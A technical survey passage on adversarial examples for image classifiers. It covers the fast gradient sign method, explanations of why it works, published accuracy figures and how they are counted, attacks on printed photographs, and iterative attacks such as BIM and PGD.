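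If deep networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, the two should make similar mistakes. In a second test, Goodfellow and colleagues made FGSM images on a maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, softmax regression (a single-layer linear classifier) and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular centre. Softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network for 84.6% of the images that both misclassified. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

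Two models that picked evenly and independently among nine wrong classes would agree 11% of the time. But mistakes tend to bunch in a few classes, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Comparing the two shallow models is therefore more useful than looking at either figure alone, and the comparison supports the linear explanation. The RBF network also matched softmax regression's class 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took as a sign that the RBF network, too, behaves partly like a linear model.

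The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM images made with ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test images. An RBF unit's response fades as an image moves away from the training data, whereas a linear score keeps growing. This fading also makes the network generalise poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models whose responses faded enough to resist the attack, the models could not fit even the training data well.

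The models differed in a similar way on images of random noise. Because these images show no digit, any class probability above 50% counted as an error. The RBF network made no errors, while softmax regression made errors on 59.8% of the images and a maxout network on 98.35%. Softmax regression is purely linear but did better here than the deep maxout network, so linearity is unlikely to be the whole cause.

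Two rival ideas did badly:

- **Generative training.** A model that also learns what real images look like might be confident only on real images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model with an error rate of 0.88% on unaltered MNIST digits. On FGSM images, its error rate was 97.5%. They left open whether some other kind of generative training would help.
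- **Averaging.** If each network has its own quirks, averaging many networks should cancel them. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the images when the attack used the whole ensemble's gradient, and 87.9% when it used one member's. Neither figure is much different from the 89.4% for a single network.

### Does the effect grow with the number of pixels?

The formula εmn suggests that larger images are easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the score w·x also grows with n if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The attack's effect relative to the score then stays constant.

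They tested this by training two linear support vector machines (SVMs) to separate MNIST 3s from 7s. A linear SVM places a flat boundary that leaves a wide margin between the classes. One was trained on the original 28 by 28 pixel images and the other on copies enlarged to 200 by 200, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took a step with an ℓ2 size of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. These are root-mean-square changes of 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so having 51 times as many pixels made almost no difference to the change needed in each pixel.

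The comparison with random noise still holds despite this objection. As an image grows, the score and the effect of the sign step can both increase in proportion to n, while the effect of independent noise increases only with √n. But because the score can grow as fast as the effect of the step, the number of pixels alone doesn't explain why a small ε is enough.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made a different correction in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Networks usually start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. The mean weight magnitude m then shrinks like 1/√n, so the attack's change to the score, εmn, grows like √n. With random weights, the score does not grow with n, so the change becomes larger relative to the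 score as images get larger.

They proved that the √n rule holds for ReLU networks at the start of training, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of architecture. The proof assumes that the weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs, that the weights within a unit are uncorrelated, and that weights in different layers are independent. It also assumes that each ReLU switches off half its inputs independently of the weights. It does not cover residual networks, where some connections skip layers.

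To test whether the rule holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same, but the networks became more vulnerable as the images grew. The ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grew in proportion to √n, which increases eightfold from the smallest images to the largest. Training on attacked images weakened this growth and, at high enough strength, removed it.

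The strength of regularisation (any restraint on weights or gradients during training) may explain the conflict with the SVM result. Tanay and Griffin penalised large weights in their SVMs so heavily that, they note, a weaker penalty would have lowered the error rate.

### Boundaries that run close to the images

Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity and high dimension are not sufficient for adversarial images, by building a linear problem with many pixels and no such images. In both classes, the left half of a 100-by-100 image is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and roughly equal weights on the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, a change of about 0.5 per pixel, and a person would also place that image halfway between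 the classes.

The example also casts doubt on one use of the linear explanation, which is to measure how linear a network is by how much accuracy it loses under FGSM. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) does this in its study of ways to alter data so that it becomes useless for training. Two exactly linear classifiers can lose very different amounts of accuracy. At ε = 0.25, the black-and-white classifier should lose almost none, while the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression for 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

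Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is mainly about the position of the boundary. Real images fill only a thin part of image space. A boundary that tilts in a direction in which the images hardly vary can separate two classes within that part and still lie close to it. For a flat boundary, they measure the tilt by the angle between its weight vector and the line joining the two classes' mean images. If the boundary passes through the midpoint of that line, each mean's distance from the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the angle.

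Suppose the data follow a normal distribution, and the images' variance in the direction in which the boundary tilts is a millionth of their variance in the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° then changes only 0.2% of the predicted labels, so accuracy on ordinary images barely changes. But the distance from a class mean to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16 of its maximum in the simplest case, where the tilt accounts for the whole angle.

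On the 3s and 7s, the angle was about 4° with the strongest regularisation and 83° with weak regularisation, and the test error was lowest in between. With strong regularisation, the perturbation looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, but with weak regularisation it was faint and noise-like, as in the panda picture. Tanay and Griffin concluded that such faint perturbations come from overfitting and suggested that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same problem, but their experiments used only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

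Stutz and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial images also exist inside the region of natural images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raises this as a difficulty for theories that locate the weakness just outside that region. It attributes adversarial images instead to the high dimension of the set of images that a network recognises as one concept.

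Boundary tilting and the linear explanation are largely compatible. A single gradient step can still cross a tilted flat boundary. The tilt explains why the boundary is so near. The sign step reaches it when random noise does not because the effects of its small pixel changes add up.

### Fragile patterns and overlapping features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to the data. They argued that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot interpret and a small perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns.

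*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes training a new network on images that had been altered to make another network predict a chosen wrong class, with each image labelled as that class. To a person, most of the pictures would look mislabelled, yet the new network classified ordinary images well. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real images. In another experiment, ordinary training produced a fairly robust network when the training images were filtered to keep only robust features.

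These results weaken the idea that adversarial images are only a by-product of overfitting, because overfitted patterns would not help on new images. They don't contradict the arithmetic of the linear explanation. A non-robust feature may well be a faint pattern spread over many pixels, the kind that a sign step can reverse at a small ε.

Later work disputes how much the theory explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates images that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. If both kinds exist, no single explanation covers every adversarial image.

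Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another cause. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In toy models, reducing or increasing superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they report only that adversarial training changed superposition, which is weaker evidence that superposition is the cause. They write that there is still "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism".

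### A theorem for random networks

For networks with random weights, there is a proof that one gradient step is enough. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, considered a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σₗ aₗ ψ(wₗ·x)

The sign of f(x) gives the predicted class, and ψ is the activation function. The entries of each weight vector wₗ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1/d, and each aₗ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has ℓ2 norm √d, so a typical pixel value has magnitude 1. The attacker moves to x + η∇f(x), where η has the opposite sign to f(x) and a magnitude proportional to √log(1/γ).

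The theorem states that this step changes the predicted class with probability at least 1 − γ. The step's ℓ2 size is at most a constant times √log(1/γ), whatever the values of d and k. Relative to the image, the step therefore shrinks like 1/√d. The conditions depend on the activation function:

- If ψ is smooth, meaning that it isn't constant and both its slope and the rate at which the slope changes have upper limits, k must be at least a constant times log³(1/γ), and d at least a constant times log(k/γ) · log(1/γ).
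- If ψ is a ReLU, k must be at least a constant times d log²d, and d/log d at least a constant times log⁴(k) · log(1/γ).

Both versions allow a hidden layer much wider than the input, but not exponentially wide. The exponentially wide case remains open, as does a narrow range of widths around k = d for ReLUs.

The proof shows that, with high probability, f(x) and the length of its gradient are both of order 1. It also shows that the gradient stays nearly the same over any distance much shorter than √d. The function is therefore almost linear over a region far larger than the step, and a step of constant length is enough to take f(x) past zero.

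In experiments, Bubeck and colleagues searched for a step with |η| below 20. They found one for every sample when d and k were above 50. Deeper networks, with up to six hidden layers, gave the same result at larger values of d and k.

The theorem concerns the raw gradient, but the argument should also apply to the sign step. A sign step with ε of order 1/√d also has an ℓ2 size of order 1, and it changes f by an amount of order 1 because a random network's gradient spreads over all d inputs.

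Several papers extend this theory. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) studies deeper networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that, for a broader class of activation functions, the relative size of the step tends to zero as the input and hidden layer grow. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) study convolutional networks.

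### How far linear behaviour extends after training

Training considerably changes how large a perturbation can be before the derivatives at the original image no longer predict its effect well. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, studied encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features. They compared the actual change in the features with the change predicted by the derivatives at the original image. For each image, they recorded the smallest perturbation at which the two changes differed by more than 10% in squared size or in the cosine of the angle between them.

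Across seven trained encoders and 1,000 ImageNet images, the median step size at which the prediction failed in random directions was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels. The prediction failed even sooner in the direction to which the encoder was most sensitive, and the features then moved much less than predicted. Kurakin and colleagues used ImageNet budgets of between 2 and 16 grey levels, well beyond this range.

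Training shortened the linear range. The median fell from 13.2 grey levels to 0.12 for the encoder ConvNeXt-T, and from 6.9 to 0.16 for the encoder ViT-S/16. ResNet-50 fell only from 0.26 to 0.15. The long linear stretch in Bubeck and colleagues' proof is therefore a poor guide to trained networks.

The gradient's sign remains useful even when the step is too large for the gradient's size to predict the change accurately. ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike the training data, takes one gradient-sign step of 0.357 grey levels to change the logarithm of the network's highest class probability. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested it on four ImageNet classifiers. The logarithm moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of the images, but the median change was 31% to 64% of the predicted change. An equivalent attack step would reliably raise the loss, but by much less than ε‖g‖₁.

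Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients still explain much of the vulnerability at slightly larger budgets. They attacked small CIFAR-10 networks with repeated gradient steps and a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 grey levels. The average size of a network's input gradient almost determined its vulnerability, regardless of which of several training methods they had used.

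Prediction errors have a greater effect on an attack that uses the prediction to set its step length. DeepFool calculates where the linear approximation crosses the nearest class boundary and steps 2% past that point. If the approximation were exact, the first step would change every label. In Szymkowiak and colleagues' tests, the first step changed between 8.5% and 39.4% of labels, depending on the classifier. Its median size was 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels. FGSM instead takes the largest step its budget allows, and even a one-level step is roughly 8 to 17 times as long as DeepFool's first step. It can therefore change the label even when its effect is much smaller than predicted.

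## Published results for the one-step attack

The share of images on which FGSM succeeds depends on the network, the budget, and the counting method, which often differs between papers.

### Accuracy, error and success

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right after the attack. The error rate is the remaining share. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong, and researchers usually count only images that it got right before the attack.

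Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right. FGSM turns 520 of these into mistakes and accidentally corrects 20 of the other 200, so 300 images are right after the attack. This single run gives several different figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Accuracy if the program leaves the 200 original mistakes alone | 280 / 1,000 | 28% |
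| Error rate | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Attack success rate, over images originally right | 520 / 800 | 65% |
| New mistakes as a share of all images | 520 / 1,000 | 52% |
| Accuracy under attack divided by original accuracy | 30 / 80 | 0.375 |

The error rate and the success rate are nearly the same on MNIST, where good classifiers get about 99% of the digits right, but they can differ by ten points or more on ImageNet.

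*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, by Kurakin and colleagues, reports that FGSM with ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale produced error rates of 62% to 70% on four Inception networks, each attacked with its own gradients. Another table in the paper gives 100% for the same kind of attack on each network, because it includes only adversarial images that had already fooled the network they came from.

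Goodfellow and colleagues also report mean confidence, the average probability that a classifier gives to its wrong answers. This matters because an application can refuse to act on uncertain predictions. A threshold of 90% would stop a mistake made at 40% confidence but not one made at 97%. Their RBF network's mean confidence was 1.2%. With ten classes, the highest softmax probability is never below 10%, so the RBF network's outputs evidently don't have to add up to 1, and its confidence is not on the same scale as a softmax classifier's.

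### The original figures

Goodfellow and colleagues gave these results for classifiers without any defence:

| Classifier | Images | ε and input scale | Error under FGSM | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25, pixels 0 to 1 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25, pixels 0 to 1 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST 3s and 7s | 0.25, pixels 0 to 1 | 99% | not given |
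| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1, preprocessed inputs | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The error rate on unaltered digits was 1.6% for the logistic regression and about 1% for maxout networks of this kind. The CIFAR-10 budget was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed inputs.

The shallow softmax model made more mistakes than the deep maxout network, but with less confidence. The linear explanation predicts the higher error rate, because a single sign step is close to the best possible attack on a single-layer model.

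A classifier that guesses among ten digits is wrong 90% of the time, so an error rate of 89.4% could in principle mean that the attack had erased the digits. People can still read them, which rules this out. Erasure would not explain the 99% error rate for logistic regression, since guessing between two classes gives only 50% errors. High confidence is weaker evidence that the image still contains a digit, because a maxout network's mistakes on pure random noise had a mean confidence of 92.8%.

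Goodfellow and colleagues also started from random noise and took one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. They counted a success when the network gave that class a probability of at least 50%. The success rate was 100% for frogs and trucks, 24.7% for aeroplanes, and 75.3% on average over the ten classes. A targeted success rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of target classes.

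### A flat curve on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They measured top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first choice, and top-5 accuracy, which accepts the true label among its first five choices. Even the smallest budget, ε = 2 out of 255, halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%.

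Larger budgets raised the error rate only slightly. Kurakin and colleagues reported a top-1 error rate of about 63% to 69% on Inception v3 for ε from 2 to 32. The model misclassifies about 22% of unaltered images. If it still misclassified all of those after the attack, the attack succeeded on between 53% and 60% of the others.

They also give separate figures for a copy of the network after 90,000 training steps:

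| ε (0 to 255) | None | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |

An eightfold increase in the budget lowered accuracy by only four points. With 50,000 images, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 points, so the decline is too large to be sampling error. The error rate of 59.3% at ε = 2 is below the 63% to 69% range, so a difference of a few points between a replication and the published range doesn't necessarily mean the code is faulty.

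The curve is flat because FGSM computes one pattern of signs per image, and ε only scales it. Raising ε from 2 to 32 moves the image further in the same direction, even if another direction would work better. The pattern depends only on the gradient at the original image, so some pixel changes that raise the loss at first may start to lower it as ε grows. Some images that are misclassified after a short step can be classified correctly after a longer one, while others are misclassified only after the longer step, and these two effects nearly cancel.

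Above ε = 32, accuracy falls again, to almost zero at ε = 128. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation making the picture unrecognisable even to people. They therefore limited their later experiments to ε ≤ 16.

The network's 36.7% accuracy at ε = 16 is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the strongest attack at that ε. Attacks that take repeated small steps can reduce accuracy much further.

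The network's size made little difference. Kurakin and colleagues report that adding two blocks of layers to Inception v3 raised its accuracy under the one-step least-likely-class attack by two to three points. When they varied the number of filters from half to twice the usual number, undefended networks kept the largest share of their accuracy at an intermediate number.

### Printed photographs

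An attacker cannot always feed exact pixel values to a classifier. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. They compared FGSM with the basic iterative method and a version of that method that steps towards the least likely class. Both iterative attacks take many steps of one grey level. The researchers did not adjust any of the attacks to allow for the camera.

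Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio placed clean and adversarial versions of each image side by side on pages with QR codes in the corners, and saved the pages as lossless PNG files. They converted the files to PDF and printed them at 600 dots per inch on a Ricoh MP C5503 office printer. They then photographed the pages with a handheld Nexus 5X phone in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the paper. A program used the QR codes to correct the perspective and crop each image, and Inception v3 classified the result. If the program failed to find a corner, they discarded the whole photo, which typically removed 3% to 6% of the images and never more than 10%.

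Each combination of attack and ε was tested on two sets of 102 images. One set was random. The other contained only images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when adversarial, with the true label outside the top five. The network's first choice also had to have a probability of at least 0.8. This second set represents the case where an attacker can choose which picture to show.

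They measured how many attacks the camera undid with the destruction rate:

d = (images right when clean, wrong when adversarial, and right again in the photo) / (images right when clean and wrong when adversarial)

The top-1 results were:

| Attack | ε | Accuracy on clean photos (random set) | Accuracy on adversarial photos (random set) | Destruction rate, random set | Destruction rate, selected set |
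|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| FGSM | 8 | 70.6% | 49.0% | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| FGSM | 4 | 72.5% | 52.9% | 46.7% | 32.4% |
| FGSM | 2 | 65.7% | 54.5% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Basic iterative | 8 | 72.5% | 51.0% | 52.1% | 64.7% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 63.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% | 77.5% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 70.7% | 62.6% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
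| Least likely class | 16 | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| Least likely class | 8 | 76.5% | 69.6% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 76.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| Least likely class | 2 | 71.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

FGSM attacks survived printing and photographing best at every ε. At ε = 16, accuracy on the adversarial images was 36.3% before printing and 36.4% in the photos. Photographing the prints undid some of the attacks but caused about as many new mistakes on adversarial images that the network had classified correctly as files. In the selected set, about 95% of the FGSM images at ε = 16 were still misclassified in the photos.

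The least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest on the image files at ε = 16, but photographing the images removed most of its effect. At ε = 4, accuracy on photos of the attacked images was only one percentage point lower than on photos of clean images.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography easily destroy. This would also explain why selecting confident mistakes helped FGSM but made the iterative attacks more fragile, since an iterative attack may reach high confidence by fitting its changes closely to exact pixel values. FGSM also moves almost every pixel by the full ε, whereas iterative attacks often change pixels by less.

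The samples are small. The 12.5% destruction rate is about six images out of 48, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 25%. Each row also has its own random images, and accuracy on the clean photos ranges from 64% to 80%, so it is safer to compare clean and adversarial photos within a row than adversarial photos across rows. The ordering of the attacks is more reliable than any one figure because it holds at all four budgets and in both sets.

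A further test on 1,000 images at ε = 16 used digital transformations instead of the camera. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks, and FGSM was again the most durable. As a demonstration, Kurakin and colleagues also showed some printed images to a phone app that ran a different network. The app mislabelled them too, but the researchers did not measure a success rate.

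### Current networks

Many current classifiers are vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into square patches and uses attention, a learned weighting, to combine information from all the patches. In *Protego*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) attacked three undefended ImageNet transformers with ε = 0.0625, or about 16 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. ViT-B/16, which uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, kept half of its original accuracy, compared with 48% for Inception v3 at the same nominal budget nine years earlier.

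Three other papers give comparable figures. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) covers transformers and ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) tests a ResNet-50. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) tests a ViT on CIFAR-10. The sizes in the table are based on the assumption that each paper states its ε for pixels from 0 to 1.

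| Source | Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Share kept | Size of change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3 | 76.8% | 36.7% | 48% | 16 |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 79.3% | 39.8% | 50% | 16 |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 32.7% | 43% | 16 |
| Wu and colleagues | DeiT-Tiny | 72.3% | 25.9% | 36% | 16 |
| *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier* | ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 15.5% | 23% | about 48 (from PSNR) |
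| *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier* | ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 52.5% | 65% | about 49 (from PSNR) |
| *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier* | ViT-B/16 | 80.0% | 46.8% | 58% | about 49 (from PSNR) |
| *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier* | ViT-L/16 | 78.8% | 48.2% | 61% | about 48 (from PSNR) |
| *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation* | ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 17.1% | 21% | 25.5 |
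| *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods* | ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | 22.6% | 23% | 8 |

One step still causes many errors in these networks, but on ImageNet it often leaves a third to a half of the images correctly classified. Stronger attacks cause errors on most of those remaining images. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small sign steps from a random starting point, reduced the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' three transformers to between 0.9% and 5.1%.

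Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 transformer also levels off, but at a lower value. It was 22.6% at ε = 8/255, 16.0% at 16/255, 13.2% at 32/255 and 12.7% at 64/255. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The paper labels its results as ℓ1 attacks, in which the limit applies to the sum of all the changes. But FGSM altered all 150,528 values, so its figures make sense only as max-norm results. In the same table, PGD leaves accuracy unchanged, probably because a total change of 64/255 across a whole image is negligible. The comparison therefore doesn't show that FGSM is stronger than PGD.

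Several of the other figures also need care:

- **Wu and colleagues** report a largest pixel change of about 2.06 for FGSM, 33 times their ε. Clipping a normalised image to between 0 and 1 could cause this, because black is at about −2.1 in the red channel after the usual ImageNet normalisation. Some of the lost accuracy would then come from the clipping. Their attack success rates also don't quite fit their formula, which divides by all images. Dividing by the images originally classified correctly comes closest.
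- ***Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier*** gives the size of each change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in which a higher number means a smaller change. The FGSM values of about 14.5 dB correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 48 grey levels, while those for PGD correspond to about three. The two attacks therefore didn't make changes of similar size, unless the PSNR calculation is wrong.
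- ***Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation*** calls its perturbations "minimal", but its ε of 0.1 is well above the 16 grey levels at which Kurakin and colleagues stopped.

*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026) reports much higher success rates at small budgets. On 500 images, FGSM succeeded against a ResNet50 94.2% of the time at ε = 0.001, 97.6% at 0.01 and 99.0% at 0.1. An ε of 0.001 is a quarter of a grey level, but the PSNR reported at that budget corresponds to a change of 0.71 levels. Rounding every pixel value down to a whole number would produce exactly this change, because slightly darkened values would drop a full level and slightly brightened ones would stay the same.

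At ε = 0.01, the PSNR corresponds to a change of 2.5 grey levels for ResNet50 but 1.6 for MobileNetV2, a small network for phones. The two networks probably use different input scales, so the same ε allowed a larger change for ResNet50. EfficientNetB0 failed on 100% of images at both ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.01 while its PSNR stayed constant, which the paper attributes to internal scaling. If the size of the change didn't depend on ε, the scaling may have caused the failures, rather than the attack.

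For two other important kinds of network, the available evidence comes from stronger attacks. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) gives FGSM results only for adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers. It tests the ordinary versions with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and finds that all the ordinarily trained networks have poor robustness, although ViTs withstand large perturbations better than the others. It also gives inconsistent FGSM accuracies for one adversarially trained transformer, Swin-B, with 63.2% in one table and 73.4% in another, although the model's other three scores are identical.

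CLIP learns to match images with text and can classify pictures without training on labelled examples of each class. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) tests it with ten-step PGD. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 0.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.4% to 12.2% on STL-10, another set of small photographs. These results show that CLIP is vulnerable, but not how much a single step would lower its accuracy.

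### Comparing architectures with one step

Researchers also use FGSM to compare network designs. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) acknowledge that many defences can stop FGSM but consider it useful for studying an architecture's natural robustness. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 while leaving the filters that combine neighbouring pixels at their random starting values. At ε = 1/255, these networks withstood FGSM better than fully trained ones. The advantage remained under PGD, which the researchers limited to two steps because more made the attack too strong for a good comparison.

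Ranking classifiers by their accuracy under FGSM alone can be misleading. A small perturbation budget and a second attack make the comparison more credible. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) traces early claims that transformers are more robust to comparisons between large, heavily pre-trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. When researchers matched size and training, the convolutional networks did as well as the transformers or better under PGD.

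The ranking of two models can reverse when the attack changes. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) compares DeiT-S, a small transformer, with versions of a model that selects which patches to process. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, one version had an accuracy of 30.6% under FGSM, compared with 24.4% for DeiT-S. Under PGD, that version had an accuracy of 0.7%, compared with 1.0% for DeiT-S.

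## Repeated steps and transfer to other models

An iterative attack replaces FGSM's single step of size ε with several smaller ones and recomputes the gradient signs after each. On undefended networks, this usually raises the success rate to nearly 100%. But the resulting images often work less well on other networks than FGSM's do, and much of the later work on sign attacks has tried to improve this transfer.

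### The basic iterative method

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM) in their paper on printed photographs. It starts at the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Clip is the earlier rule that enforces both the pixel range and the budget. It measures every change from the original image, so the total never exceeds ε.

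The repeated-step attack changed each pixel by one grey level per step. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the maximum allowed change to a pixel. This gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. This rule of thumb lets pixels reach the maximum change while limiting the computation. At ε = 16, a pixel can move in the wrong direction twice and still finish 16 levels from its original value.

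Many later papers call the method I-FGSM and set α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps. The total change then cannot exceed ε, so pixels only need clipping to their valid range. However, with ten steps of 1.6 levels, a pixel's change reaches the limit of 16 only if all ten signs agree, and is only 12.8 if one sign differs.

BIM recomputes the gradient's signs after each step, whereas FGSM relies on its initial signs, which may be wrong further along the path. Suppose the loss rises as a pixel brightens by up to five levels and then falls. At ε = 16, FGSM overshoots the peak by 11 levels, whereas BIM reaches the peak and then moves back and forth around it. On a linear model, the signs stay the same, so recomputing them changes nothing. In the three-pixel example, three steps of 0.05 take the score from 0.4 to 0.225, 0.05 and −0.125, the same final score as one step of 0.15.

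The version of the formula in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* needs correcting before use. As printed, it starts from zero instead of the original image and clips each step instead of the total change. That clipping would leave steps smaller than ε unchanged, so their sum could exceed the budget.

### Aiming at the least likely class

The iterative least-likely-class method repeats the one-step attack "step l.l.", using the target class selected for the original image at every step. The step size, number of steps and clipping are the same as in BIM.

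Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods on an undefended Inception v3 with a clean top-1 accuracy of 78.3%:

| Attack | Measure | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | top-1 accuracy | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM | top-5 accuracy | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Iterative least likely class | top-1 accuracy | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative least likely class | top-5 accuracy | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

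The targeted attack benefited more from a larger ε. Its one-step version left accuracy at 29.5% at ε = 16, so nearly all of the targeted attack's strength came from repeating the step.

At ε = 16, BIM left the true label in first place on 25.9% of the images and pushed it out of the top five on 71.2%. The label fell to between second and fifth on only 2.9%.

The table also shows that BIM failed to find many adversarial images within its budget. Any image that the network assigns to the least likely class also counts as a success for an untargeted attack, as long as that class is wrong. A perfect untargeted attack at ε = 16 would therefore have left accuracy at 0.7% or lower.

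### Random starts

BIM always follows the same path from a given image, so if it gets stuck, running it again doesn't help. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead started each run at a random point within the budget, which lets an attacker make several runs and keep the best result. They called the attack projected gradient descent (PGD), the general name for taking gradient steps and returning to the permitted region after each one. For the max norm, returning to the region means clipping. Some papers also use the name PGD for attacks without a random start.

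A random start can increase the number of steps a pixel needs to reach the edge of its permitted range. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. A pixel that starts at −0.3 from its original value can reach at most +0.1 in 40 steps, and would need 60 to reach +0.3.

To see whether the starting point matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Yet the end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, so each image had many different adversarial versions of similar strength. Some perturbations pointed, on balance, against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient's signs could not have found them.

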